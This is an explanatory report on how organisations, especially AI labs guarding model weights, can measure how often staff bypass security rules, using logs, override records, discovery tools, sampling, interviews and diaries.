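# Measuring Security Workarounds Through Telemetry, Interviews and Anonymous Surveys

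## What a security workaround is and what measuring one requires

People use a security workaround when they deliberately break a security rule or bypass a control to get legitimate work done. For example, a nurse might keep working under a colleague's login because signing in again would keep a patient waiting. In *Mismorphism*, Smith, Koppel and colleagues (2015) report workarounds among well-meaning users in fields from healthcare to finance.

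An organisation seldom knows how often its staff work around a security rule. Staff have little reason to mention it, the work gets done, and nothing visibly breaks. Managers keep planning as if the rule were being followed. *Workarounds and trade-offs in information security* (Woltjer, 2017) adds that a workaround may create new vulnerabilities. The problem is especially serious for companies that build the most capable AI models, because part of their security depends on staff following rules about one kind of file.

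### Model weights and why the rules slow people down

That file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) noted that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, but RAND thinks it might be possible to infer that from the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recover the copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model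 that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two; the press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral.

Labs have weight-access rules, which set who may read, copy or move model weights, from where, and with whose approval. RAND describes five levels of strictness. At the second, a researcher may still copy weights to a separate server to work on them, provided the lab's rules on encryption and logging cover that copy too. The third level is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders, and it changes daily work much more. Each full copy needs the approval of several people, including a key executive, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make one. Security staff review every sensitive action before it goes ahead, which RAND concedes "may introduce a significant delay".

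Software compatibility is a more awkward problem than waiting. RAND notes that much of the popular software for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) reads the full weights directly, which the third level's rules don't allow. One of RAND's substitutes lets researchers run any code they like beside the weights, but limits each researcher to about a gigabyte of output a month. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called a cut that deep unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

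Labs have adopted some of these measures. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists two-party authorization for access to weights. There is a little public evidence of the friction. SiliconANGLE (2025), relaying the Financial Times, reported that tighter compartments at OpenAI had slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One unnamed person said that "you either had everything or nothing" but thought access had since become more finely graded. The complaint was about company secrets in general, not weights in particular.

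Woltjer has some evidence from outside AI that friction of this kind leads to workarounds. In a survey of 156 Swedish white-collar workers, those who saw more conflict between security and their other goals reported more improvised solutions (a correlation of 0.351, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and more plain non-compliance (0.536). Improvisation also went with more security knowledge (0.257), which counts against the idea that people work around rules because they don't understand them. All of this is self-reported, and someone who has broken a rule has a motive for calling it unworkable, so the causation could run partly backwards. People in organisations that handle highly sensitive information, as AI labs do, saw somewhat more of these conflicts (0.265).

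### Four explanations for one log entry

Suppose a lab's logs show that someone copied a full model to a server outside the research environment and was the only person to approve the transfer.

Perhaps a researcher needed a debugging tool that runs only on that server. The second approver was asleep in another time zone and the experiment had to start that night, so she copied the weights without the second approval, meaning to delete them in the morning. This is a workaround because she knew the rule and deliberately broke it to do her job.

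Or perhaps a colleague ran his usual backup script, unaware that its default destination had changed since last month. Fixing the script would prevent another such mistake, but neither fixing scripts nor training would have changed what she did.

It could also be an approved exception. The security team may have agreed in writing that the interpretability group could make such copies alone until a replacement tool was ready, and nobody told whoever maintains the logs. In that case, no one broke a rule. Or an employee may have copied the weights to sell them to a competitor, and the entry records a theft.

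These cases differ in the person's knowledge, permission and intent, none of which a server records reliably. Workarounds and theft are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the person knows the rule and may not want to be noticed. This is one reason for a lab to care about workarounds that do no damage themselves. If unapproved copies are routine, a thief's copy attracts no attention.

*Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers from information systems research, the field that studies how organisations use computers, and found that they used the word "workaround" for different things. It proposes that a workaround is an alternative path to the same goal, taken when something blocks the designed path, that leaves the block at least partly in place. One earlier paper had counted hospital employees who lost their jobs for looking up a wounded congresswoman's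 medical records, and another had counted staff who deliberately brought viruses to work from a home computer. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk reject both cases because neither employer had designed a path to the goal in question. They also found that a study of business software had wrongly put a company's purchase of extra software, to cover what its main system could not do, in a category separate from workarounds, though the purchase fits the common use of the word.

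The definition used here differs from theirs in two ways. It requires a security rule, so buying extra software counts only if a rule forbade it. It also includes cases where the approved route is merely slow, as it was for the researcher whose approver was asleep. Either choice can be defended, but a study has to make it before counting, because including snoopers and saboteurs changes what is being measured.

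### What "how often?" leaves open

To measure how often people work around a rule, a researcher must first specify the rule, the period, the unit and the denominator. The following example illustrates this with an invented lab and invented figures.

The invented lab has 300 staff with clearance to work with model weights. A second person must approve any copy leaving the research environment. In one quarter, staff run 20,000 sessions in which they copy weights, and 30 people break the rule in a total of 60 of those sessions. For simplicity, assume that all 60 are workarounds rather than mistakes or thefts, and that there are no approved exceptions. The managers know how many staff and sessions there are, but want to find out how many sessions break the rule and how many people are responsible.

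The measured rate of a workaround depends on whether events or people are counted. If 30 of 300 staff used a workaround in 60 of 20,000 sessions, the rate is 0.3% of sessions but 10% of staff. The second figure is the prevalence, the share of staff who used a workaround in a stated period. Both are correct, but a manager who hears "0.3%" will probably leave the rule alone, while one who hears "one in ten" may start to wonder whether staff can follow it. The event count is better for judging exposure, since each unapproved copy is one more that could be stolen, and the head count is better for judging whether the rule suits the work.

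The denominator of 20,000 sessions includes those in which the copy never left the research environment and so could not have broken the rule. If a copy left in only one session in ten, the 60 violations would come from 2,000 opportunities. The rate would then be 3%, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all sessions, a total that is easier to get.

Suppose every quarter looks like this one. Over a year there will be 240 violations whoever commits them, but the yearly prevalence will be 10% if the same 30 people commit them each quarter and 40% if 30 new people do each time. The yearly prevalence therefore can't be calculated from the quarterly figure alone.

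Measuring workarounds requires a precisely stated rule. "A second person must approve any copy" leaves unclear whether approval can come an hour afterwards or from the copier's own junior, and whether copying part of a model counts. RAND warns that, for some common model designs, even a quarter of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities, so a lab that counts only full copies could miss events it ought to worry about. An auditor and a researcher who read the rule differently will report different numbers from identical behaviour.

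### Misses, false alarms and untruthful answers

Even with all four settled, no method detects every workaround. Much of the evidence comes from telemetry, the records that computers, networks and access systems automatically produce of activity on them. A discovery tool is software that searches telemetry for unapproved services, devices or data copies. Suppose the invented lab runs such a tool over its quarter, and it flags 90 sessions, 45 of which turn out to be workarounds.

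The detection rate is the share of real workarounds that a method picks up: here 45 of 60, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged events that turn out to be real: 45 of 90, or 50%. A lab can work out precision by investigating the sessions that the tool flagged. It cannot work out the detection rate in that way, because doing so means knowing about the 15 sessions that the tool missed. With both figures in hand, the correction is simple:

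true number = flagged events × precision ÷ detection rate = 90 × 0.5 ÷ 0.75 = 60

If a tool detects 45 workarounds and its detection rate is unknown, people tend to assume, without saying so, that the rate is 100% and report 45. A lab that guesses 90% will report 50. The correction depends entirely on the detection rate, which the tool's own output does not include.

The share of sessions a tool catches also differs from the share of people it catches. If each of the 30 people broke the rule exactly twice, and the tool had an independent three-in-four chance of catching each session, it would catch at least one session for about 28 of them, since the chance of missing both is one in sixteen. But misses are rarely independent. If all 15 missed sessions came from a single route that the tool did not cover, about seven people who used only that route would never appear in the results.

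Surveys and interviews introduce other errors. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer that makes one look good. Non-response bias arises when people who don't answer differ from those who do. It can be impossible to tell from the result which bias is present. If half of the invented lab's 300 staff reply to a survey, all honestly, but only 10 of the 30 rule-breakers are among them, the survey finds 10 in 150, or 6.7%. If everybody replies and 10 of the 30 lie, the survey finds 20 in 300, also 6.7%. The true figure is 10% in both cases, but chasing replies helps only in the first.

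Protecting the people who answer may help with both, but anonymous and confidential surveys protect them differently. In an anonymous survey nobody can link an answer to a person, while in a confidential survey somebody can but promises not to reveal it. An employee who has copied model weights without approval has good reason to care about the difference.

Measuring workarounds can also change how staff behave. The observer effect occurs when people change their behaviour because they know they are being observed, so a lab that announces a log review may record fewer workarounds than usual that quarter. Monitoring can also have a chilling effect, where staff hold back lawful or useful acts, such as asking the security team a question or reporting a problem. This can leave the lab less safe than it was before the measurement began.

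### Three families of evidence

Telemetry, searched with discovery tools, is the best source on how common workarounds are. It covers every session the systems record, including those of people who wouldn't admit to a workaround, but it contains almost no information about why people use them.

To learn why people work around security controls, a lab has to use interviews and workplace observation. Researchers know this side of the subject best. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk found only one quantitative study in their review, and they called for more surveys and system data to test what the interviews had suggested.

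Anonymous surveys are best for finding out who will admit to a workaround. They don't identify individuals, but they can show what share of staff, and which kinds of staff, will acknowledge one when nobody can trace the answer back to them.

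## Counting workarounds from logs and discovery tools

The researcher whose second approver was asleep copied a model to a server outside the research environment on her own approval. For the lab to include that copy as one workaround in its quarterly count, its systems must record the copy, collect the record in a central store, compare it with the rule and flag it. A person must then review the flag and add it to the count. Her copy can be missed at any of these steps, and most of them can also add a workaround that never happened.

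Whether logs reveal that someone copied a file as a workaround depends on what the source machine records. A log of each file read, with the account, time and destination, gives the lab evidence of the copy, but if the machine records only sign-ins, that session looks like any other. Cases are also lost after recording. A server that stops sending its records for a week appears to have had no workarounds that week, and a lab that deletes raw records after 30 days can't use them to answer a question about last quarter. If two systems report the same copy and nobody notices the duplication, the lab counts it twice.

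Someone has to turn the rule "a second person must approve any copy leaving the research environment" into a test that software can run on the records. The test needs current lists of approvals and of the servers that count as outside that environment. If the server list is a month old, a legitimate copy to a new research machine looks like a violation. Matching by name also causes errors. *Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* (2021) searched log files from open-source projects for signs of security tools, and its software found the tool name "phan" inside the email address stephan@example.com.

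Organizations set the threshold for most alerts partly by how many alerts their reviewers can handle. If an employee's copying falls below the threshold, no one reviews it. If someone does review it, they will probably have to ask the employee about it to rule out a mistake, an approved exception or a theft.

If an employee's transfer fails twice and she restarts it each time, the log records three transfers for one decision to use the workaround. Zaheri, Famelis and Syriani (2025), in *How Users Employ Workarounds in Software Forms*, had 15 volunteers type prepared records into forms, and 675 of the entries did not fit the form. No security rule was involved, but the counting problem is the same. They counted 920 workarounds in those 675 entries because, when a volunteer combined several types on one entry, they counted each type separately.

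### Counting overrides

Some controls let people proceed after a warning, through a bypass option, emergency access or a formal exception, and the log records that they did. This removes much of the guesswork, because nobody has to infer from the pattern of events that someone departed from the normal route.

In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied an override of this kind at a US software company with more than a thousand developers. Programs often need passwords or keys to connect to other services, and developers sometimes leave these "secrets" in the code, where anyone with access to the shared repository can read them. The company scans all code that developers send to the repository and blocks any batch that seems to contain a secret. The developer can then remove the suspected secret, abandon the attempt, or bypass the warning once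 or permanently.

Between June 2019 and May 2020 the scanner handled 18 million batches and issued about 142,000 warnings. Developers bypassed 51.4% of the warnings, 44.2% once and 7.2% permanently. They removed the suspected secret in 26.2% of cases and abandoned the attempt in 22.4%.

Not all of the roughly 73,000 bypasses in a year were workarounds. The company's rule forbade storing real secrets in the repository, and the bypass existed because the scanner makes mistakes, so a developer who bypassed a mistaken warning broke no rule. The logs couldn't distinguish these bypasses from those involving real secrets, so the researchers sent an anonymous survey to 451 developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous seven days, and 113 answered. Half said that the flagged text was not a secret or that it was already in the code. Another 36% said that the secret was real: 14% had since removed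 it, 8% meant to, and 14% did not intend to. The rest answered in their own words.

If those answers held for every bypass, roughly 26,000 of the 73,000 would have put a real secret into the repository. That is a large assumption, because the share among the 451 could be anywhere from 9% to 84%, depending on what the 338 who didn't reply would have said. Rahman and colleagues list the low response rate among their limitations, and they did not check the answers independently.

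They also calculate that only 7.2% of all warnings ended with a real secret that the developer would not remove (14% of the 51.4% bypassed). That figure is useful for judging lasting exposure if the developers who promised to remove a secret later did so. But it undercounts workarounds, because a developer who knowingly stores a real secret has broken the rule even if they remove it later.

At this company, developers who ended up removing a secret sent their code an average of 6.6 times between the first warning and the final action. Counting blocked attempts would therefore have made the most compliant developers look like the worst offenders. The researchers avoided this by grouping attempts into sessions. Among developers who had received at least one warning, 20% accounted for 85% of the bypassed secrets. Rahman and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including time pressure,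 habits inherited from older code and more false alarms in some projects, but they tested none of them. A manager who knows only the total can't tell whether the problem is company-wide or limited to a few teams.

The finding that developers "abandoned" 22.4% of warnings is also somewhat doubtful, because the company infers abandonment from the logs when nothing further happens on an attempt for three days. The study counts these attempts as successes for the scanner, but some of the developers may have finished the job in a way that the scanner's telemetry doesn't cover.

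Hospitals have counted overrides for longer, because a doctor may need a record that she has no standing permission to open. They usually handle this with "break the glass" access, where the system warns her, asks for a reason, logs the event and lets her in. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, covers a large hospital in Porto. Portuguese law restricts genetic reports to a defined group of specialists, and from May 2009 to the end of 2012, hospital staff outside that group tried to open such reports 5,608 times. After seeing the warning, they went ahead in 55% of cases and gave up in the rest.

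The most informative number may be that 91% of all attempts came from people outside the authorised group. When staff typed in their own reason, the most common was that they were treating the patient and had ordered the test themselves. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the hospital should review the access policy. Counting overrides can reveal this kind of mismatch between a rule and the work without anyone having to judge whether each access was right or wrong.

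Changes over time are harder to interpret. Attempts by outsiders rose from about 47 a month before the warning existed to about 127 a month afterwards, but the number of genetic reports in the system grew in about the same proportion, from 2,875 to 7,774. In 2012 the number of overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% compared with the previous two years. Ferreira and colleagues raise three possible explanations, all consistent with the log: staff had started to override only when they needed to, had switched to the ready-made reasons in the menu, or were getting the information from somewhere with less monitoring.

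In a draft standard on audit trails for health records, ISO states that log analysis becomes the primary means of controlling access where a policy has to allow for emergencies. This works only if emergencies are rare enough for someone to check them. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006) examined a hospital's logs and found that staff used the exception mechanisms too often and too widely for these to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. When overrides are this common, they no longer indicate anything unusual, and a reviewer looking for misuse has to check nearly half the users.

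### Searching for copies and services that nobody approved

When a control has no override, the lab has to search for signs of a workaround. A discovery tool might search network records for uploads to a service missing from the approved list, or scan disks for files that resemble model weights. The tool will miss some copies if the description it searches with is too narrow, but broadening the description also brings in ordinary large files.

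Scanning disks also differs from reading a log of copies, because a scan finds only the copies that exist when it runs. A weekly scan has about a one in fourteen chance of finding a copy that is deleted after twelve hours, but it will find a copy that is forgotten for a year every time it runs that year. A lab that treated the results as a fair sample of unapproved copies would therefore overestimate how long its staff keep them.

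False alarms are a bigger problem. The invented lab described earlier has 60 violations in 20,000 sessions. If its alert catches half of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions, it will produce 30 correct alerts and about 199 false ones.

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 60 | 30 |
| Did not break the rule | 19,940 | about 199 |
| Total | 20,000 | about 229 |

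Only 30 of the 229 alerts are real, a precision of 13%. Precision is this low because the 1% error rate applies to a group more than 300 times as large as the group of violations. At half an hour per alert, reviewing them would take about 115 hours a quarter to confirm 30 cases.

Skipping the review would be worse, especially for a count of people. If the 199 false alarms fell at random among the 300 staff, about 145 people would have at least one. A lab that reported everyone with an alert as a rule-breaker would put the prevalence at around half the staff, when the true figure is one in ten. Head counts that vendors publish from their own tools may be inflated in the same way. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) cites a finding that one in ten people who wrote code on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2022 exposed at least one secret, and warns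 that such tools generate many false positives.

Often the easiest way to improve precision is to run the alert only on sessions that could have broken the rule. If copies left the research environment in only 2,000 of the sessions, and the lab applied the same alert to those alone, it would get 30 real alerts and about 19 false ones, raising precision from 13% to 61%. But the lab would then depend on its records to identify those 2,000 sessions, and the alert would miss any copy that the records wrongly place inside the environment.

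False alarms also change how people treat the tool. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026) reviews research on software that scans code for vulnerabilities. More than two-thirds of the papers it covers name false positives as a recurring problem for developers, who lose time and then stop trusting the tool. *A Comparative Study* quotes an older warning by Chess and McGraw that a high share of false positives can lead to 100% false negatives, because people stop using the tool. The detection rate for workarounds can therefore fall from one quarter to the next while the software stays the same. Fewer confirmed cases in the fourth quarter may only mean that reviewers had grown tired of alerts after the first 600.

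Tool makers are trying to reduce false alarms by examining the context of a pattern match as well as the match itself. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes work with a Microsoft security team to do this for suspected secrets. This should help with dummy passwords in test code, the most common false alarm that developers described to Rahman and colleagues. It won't help when the deciding fact isn't recorded in the system, such as an exception that a manager agreed to over the phone.

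### Matching approvals against transfers

Unlike most organisations, a lab with a two-person rule should have both a list of the copies that people approved and a list of the copies that took place. It can match the two lists and examine the entries left over.

Suppose that in the invented lab's quarter, staff copied data out of the research environment 1,940 times with approval, in addition to the 60 copies that broke the rule. The approvals register has 1,960 entries because staff also requested 20 copies they never made. The transfer log records only 1,970 of the 2,000 actual copies. An analyst who compares the two lists finds 1,920 matches, 50 transfers with no approval and 40 approvals with no transfer.

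The 50 logged copies with no matching approval are possible violations. She still has to check them, because an approved copy would also go unmatched if someone filed the approval under the wrong model name. She can use the 40 approvals with no logged copy to estimate how much the log misses. She asks the people concerned and learns that 20 never made the copy and 20 did. The log therefore missed 20 of the 1,940 approved copies and recorded about 99% of them.

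The log recorded only 50 of the 60 violations, or 83%, because people who go round a rule are more likely to end up on a machine or route that the log covers badly. Assuming that it recorded 99% of violations, as it did of approved events, would give a total of about 51. Reconciliation tests how well the logging works on the approved path, so it provides little evidence about other paths.

Hospitals have a looser version of the same problem, since staff give a reason for opening a record and the hospital can check whether other events support it. A student thesis, *Using process mining to detect workarounds*, did this at a Dutch hospital for five workarounds that interviews had identified. It described patterns of legitimate behaviour one at a time, removed the cases that fitted each, and treated the remaining cases as increasingly likely to be workarounds. This method suits a lab with many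 approved exceptions, but the remaining cases will also include every legitimate one that nobody thought to describe. They may include snooping as well, since the thesis covers people whose stated reason was not the real one.

### Looking for unusual paths

All of these approaches require someone to know in advance what a workaround looks like. Process mining requires less prior knowledge. It uses event logs to reconstruct how work flows through an organisation's systems, so an analyst can pick out cases that took an unusual route.

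The analyst first groups events into traces, each the full sequence for one piece of work. At the invented lab, a trace might run from a request to copy a model through the approval and the copying to the copy's deletion. Software then measures each trace in several ways. *Whetting the sword* gives the examples of a trace's duration and the number of people or systems involved. An expert looks at the most extreme traces and decides which are workarounds. *SWORD Extractor* (van der Waal, van de Weerd and Reijers) presents a tool that guides users without much technical experience through these steps, from the raw log to a list of cases that may be workarounds.

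The way "extreme" is measured affects which cases get noticed. A simple score is the number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread) from the average. If approvals at the lab take an hour on average, with a standard deviation of an hour, a request that waited twelve hours scores 11 and goes to the top of the list. An approval that came within seconds, which may mean that nobody looked at the request, scores about −1 and sits among the ordinary cases. Times can't go below zero but can run to days, so this score will keep turning up slow cases even where the quick ones matter more. Analysts can avoid this by ranking the fastest traces separately, if they think to do so.

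A second weakness is that the software compares each trace with what people usually do rather than with the rule. If nearly everyone at the lab gets approval after the copy instead of before, the few who follow the rule will appear at the top of the list.

A model trained on examples could in principle do better than a ranking, but *Whetting the sword* notes that no datasets of workarounds exist to train one on, and that labelling traces takes a great deal of experts' time. For now, process mining is good for discovering kinds of workaround that nobody had thought of, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are, because an expert who reviews the top 30 traces doesn't learn how many workarounds are among the thousands below them.

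### Estimating what the tools missed

Every approach so far produces a count of confirmed cases but no estimate of how many it missed. There are two fairly direct ways to find out.

One way to estimate how many workarounds go undetected is to plant test events. The lab's security team makes, say, 40 copies that break the rule and keeps a sealed list of them. It uses a harmless file that its systems treat as model weights, so the test doesn't put a model at risk. If the alert and the reviewers pick up 20, the estimated detection rate is 50%. The lab then removes the planted cases from the tally and divides the remaining 30 real ones by 0.5, for an estimated total of 60.

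The 50% detection rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only 40 tests. Finding 20 of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%, which puts the total between about 45 and 88 violations. Planting 160 events and finding 80 would narrow the total to between about 52 and 71.

The reviewers mustn't know which events are tests, or even that tests are running that week, because they would look harder. The team also needs to plant the event at the start of the chain. Inserting a suspicious record directly into the central store doesn't show whether the original server would have logged the copy.

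The more serious problem is that the security team will plant the kinds of violations it knows about, which are also the kinds it wrote the alert for, so the estimated detection rate will usually be too high. In the example from the previous section, where a single uncovered route accounted for every missed session, a team that didn't know of the route would have scored its tool at 100%.

Zaheri and colleagues avoided this difficulty by planting obstacles instead of violations. They wrote the 675 awkward entries themselves, so they knew every occasion when a workaround was likely. Volunteers ignored the problem in only 22 of the entries. The resulting rate is unusually clean, but it comes from volunteers who had nothing to lose in the experiment.

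The other way is to review a random sample of all sessions, whether or not an alert flagged them. Reviewers then don't have to guess which workarounds people use. But violations are rare, so a small sample provides little information about them.

Suppose the lab picks 200 of its 20,000 sessions at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds no violation. It would be tempting to report that staff follow the rule. To see why this goes too far, imagine that 1.5% of sessions broke it. Each session drawn would then have a 98.5% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 200 were clean would be 0.985 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally stop ruling things out at that point. So the clean sample excludes rates above 1.5%, but a rate of 1.5% itself remains possible, and that would be 300 sessions a quarter, five times the real number. (A handy shortcut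 is to divide 3 by the size of a clean sample.)

At the lab's true rate of 0.3%, a sample of 200 sessions would contain no violations 55% of the time. To lower the upper bound on the violation rate to 0.3%, the lab would have to investigate 1,000 sessions and find no violations.

Sampling only from the 2,000 sessions in which a copy left the environment works much better. A sample of 200 would contain about six violations on average. If reviewers found six, the lab could estimate the quarterly total at roughly 20 to 130. That range is wide, but unlike the alert count, the estimate includes violations that no tool was set up to detect.

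*Enterprise-Driven Open Source Software* checked its automatic detection in a similar way. The researchers reviewed 400 projects by hand and found eight that the software had wrongly counted and 31 cases where it had missed a tool in use. A sample of 400 was informative there because errors were common. The researchers also emailed 664 project maintainers to ask whether the results were right, and 67 replied.

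### Where the logs run out

Neither kind of estimate can count an event that left no record. Sampling sessions will never find any copies on a personal laptop, a contractor's machine or a system that predates the central log. Even a well-covered system has deliberate gaps. Rahman and colleagues report that the scanner skipped 27% of the contents of the company's repositories because they were file types, such as images, where nobody expected to find secrets. Skipping them was probably sensible, but it meant that the count for those files was zero whatever they contained. A lab should publish its coverage next to its count, for instance by reporting what share of the machines that can hold weights send records to the central log.

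Shared accounts cause a different error, because the log records the event under the wrong name. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four health trusts and found that staff in two of them had borrowed each other's user names and passwords for the patient-record system. It also found that the trusts did not systematically follow up who had access to what. Borrowed logins don't change the number of events logged, but they can make the count of people wrong. If the 30 rule-breakers at the invented lab had used 20 accounts, the logs would show a prevalence of 6.7% instead of 10%. Borrowed logins would also let one person get around the two-person rule undetected, because a log can show only that two accounts approved a copy.

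Missing context is harder to notice from the log alone, and the people involved often have it. Of the developers who told Rahman and colleagues that they would leave a real secret in place, eight said that it belonged to something like a prototype that would never ship, and six that it protected nothing of much value. The developers had information about what a secret unlocked that the scanner lacked, so their decisions may have been reasonable. However, Rahman and colleagues point out that attackers can use a low-value secret as a foothold from which to reach something more valuable. A reviewer who has only the log entry can't judge whether the developer's decision was right.

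Logs don't show intent either. One developer in the same study bypassed a warning about a secret they thought they had removed, but they had undone the wrong change and the secret was still there. The log entry for that mistake has the same fields as the entry for a colleague who knowingly exposed a real secret to meet a deadline. Some systems prompt users for a reason when they override a control, which helps a little, but one of the heaviest users of emergency access in the Porto logs gave the same ready-made reason all 131 times.

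## Interviews, diaries and workplace observation

Through interviews, diaries and workplace observation, researchers can learn what someone was trying to do, which part of a control got in the way and what they did instead, including steps that no system records. For example, an interviewer could have asked the person in the Porto log whether the reason they gave 131 times was true. These methods all require contact with the people doing the work, so they are slow, and the interview and diary studies described here cover between 20 and 200 people each.

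### 118 interviews at one company

In *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company. The interviewees worked in the US or the UK, in departments such as customer service, finance, procurement and IT, and none ranked above lower to middle management. Three researchers conducted the interviews one to one, and each interview lasted about 50 minutes.

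The company advertised the study in its email newsletter, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 people who responded. The chief information security officer encouraged staff to take part and assured them that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. A consent form explained that the researchers would anonymise the transcripts and report only aggregated results to the company, and that participants could stop at any point. Each participant received the equivalent of $40.

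The interviewers asked employees what they knew about a set of security policies and how they had experienced them. Kirlappos (2016), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, explains that when employees complained about a mechanism, they were asked how it affected their work and what they did about it. The interviewers asked about insecure behaviour only if the interviewee had raised it first.

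Asking people about obstacles works because they usually go on to explain how they got past them. One employee said they were supposed to move files on an encrypted USB stick but didn't have one, so they used an ordinary stick and deleted the file afterwards, which they said was quicker than following the policy. A direct question about breaking the policy might have produced a more guarded answer.

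### From transcripts to causes

The researchers then analysed about a hundred hours of interviews by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages so that an analyst can collect everything different people said about the same thing. In a first pass, Kirlappos coded 30 of the interviews, starting from a list of topics such as screen locking and password behaviour. He added and split labels as he read, ended up with 143, and grouped them into 13 themes.

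For the full set, Kirlappos and his co-authors used grounded theory, in which the analyst builds an explanation from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. All three coded the same ten interviews to agree on a codebook, and one of them then coded the rest. The analyst links the codes as conditions, actions and consequences. In one example from the thesis, the conditions are slow encrypted drives, a slow network connection and staff who care more about their output than about security. The actions include using unencrypted drives, copying files onto laptops and sharing passwords. The consequences are that the company's data is more likely to leak and staff think less of its security measures.

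The paper sorts the causes of non-compliance into three groups. Some employees don't know the risk or the policy. Others know the policy, but following it takes too much time or effort. The rest can't comply because the security mechanism doesn't work for their task. People who don't know the policy aren't using a workaround, since they don't realize they are breaking it.

| What interviewees described | Interviewees (of 118) |
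|---|---|
| Writing down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 |
| Using colleagues' accounts while waiting for their own access | 13 |
| Keeping files on a laptop because the network connection was poor | 12 |
| Other unapproved practices after a control blocked their work | 43 |

Kirlappos and colleagues call many of these practices "shadow security", because staff who felt unable to follow the official rule still tried to protect the company in their own way. The employee with the USB stick deleted the file for this reason. Deleting it gave poor protection, since someone who finds the stick may be able to recover the file, and the researchers don't know whether the employee realised this. *"Shadow security" as a tool for the learning organization* (2015) reports more such practices from further interviews in a different organisation.

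The interviews also showed that staff often learned the rules second-hand. Fifty-seven interviewees said they made sense of security messages by talking to their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study said they had received no security training. One employee recalled that the first trick a colleague taught them was to have outside contacts change a file's extension so it would get through the email filter. Someone who learned the job this way may not know which habits break a rule, and could honestly tell an auditor that they always comply.

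### Why 13 of 118 is not a rate

Kirlappos and colleagues write that their counts indicate the prevalence of each behaviour in the company. But their table doesn't establish that 11% of staff use colleagues' accounts, because the interviewers didn't ask everyone directly whether they had done it. The 105 interviewees who didn't mention it could include some who had never borrowed an account, some who had but didn't think to say so, and some who preferred not to.

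Interviewees may also mention something that someone else did. The employee quoted on borrowed accounts was describing a new team member, who got his own access only after about four months, when he was about to leave. Another employee had let a colleague check their email while away for a month. If a new joiner borrows accounts from four colleagues and all five give interviews, the researchers may hear five mentions of one borrower. The question also has no time limit, so a single incident from years ago counts the same as a daily habit.

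Suppose researchers interview 40 people in the invented lab, where 30 of 300 staff broke the copying rule in a quarter, and four of the 40 are rule-breakers. Two of the four mention breaking the rule, and three other people describe seeing a colleague break it. Counting all five mentions gives a rate of 12.5%, which is close to the true 10% only by luck. With no bystander reports the figure would be 5%, and with six it would be 20%.

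Interviewing volunteers adds a bias of unknown direction, because people who volunteer to talk about security may be unusually conscientious or unusually annoyed. All 118 interviewees showed that they understood the importance of the information they handled, and 108 said that they actively protected it. This might be true of the whole company, but volunteers who want to make a good impression would probably answer the same way. Staff under the most time pressure have the most reason to take shortcuts, but they may also be the least able to spare 50 minutes. The $40 probably helped to bring in people with no strong views about security.

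The researchers wrote the questions with the company's security managers, which made the questions relevant but steered them towards mechanisms the managers already had in mind. The security chief's assurance probably made people more willing to talk about USB sticks and passwords, but it may not have persuaded them to describe acts that could get them fired. The practices in the table may therefore be the ones that staff regard as forgivable.

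For *Beyond the Office Walls*, Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub (2024) recruited 20 unpaid remote workers through LinkedIn, X and personal referrals, without going through their employers. These participants had less reason to worry that their answers would reach their managers. But they described the rules of many different employers, so the findings don't show how any one organisation's rules are working.

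Kirlappos argues in his thesis that a case study doesn't aim for statistical generalisation, which fits the evidence better than the paper's remark about prevalence. To see how widespread the behaviours were, his group presented scenarios based on the interviews to 1,488 staff at the first company and 641 at a second.

### Diaries

Interviews rely on participants' memory of past events. In a diary study, participants record each event soon after it happens, which should help capture frequent, forgettable acts such as logging in.

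Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014), in *Authentication Diary Study*, asked staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to keep a 24-hour diary of every time they had to prove their identity to a person or a system. Participants noted when and where it happened, which device and application it involved, whether they used a memory aid, any problems, and how frustrating it was on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers collected diaries from 23 volunteers and interviewed 22 of them within a month.

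The diaries contained 528 events, an average of 23 per person, but they were incomplete. Staff had to show identification to a guard to enter the campus, yet seven of the 20 people who recorded events there left this out, which gives a detection rate of 65% for this event. Nobody had any reason to hide showing identification, so they probably forgot or didn't think of it as authentication. People would presumably leave out broken rules more often.

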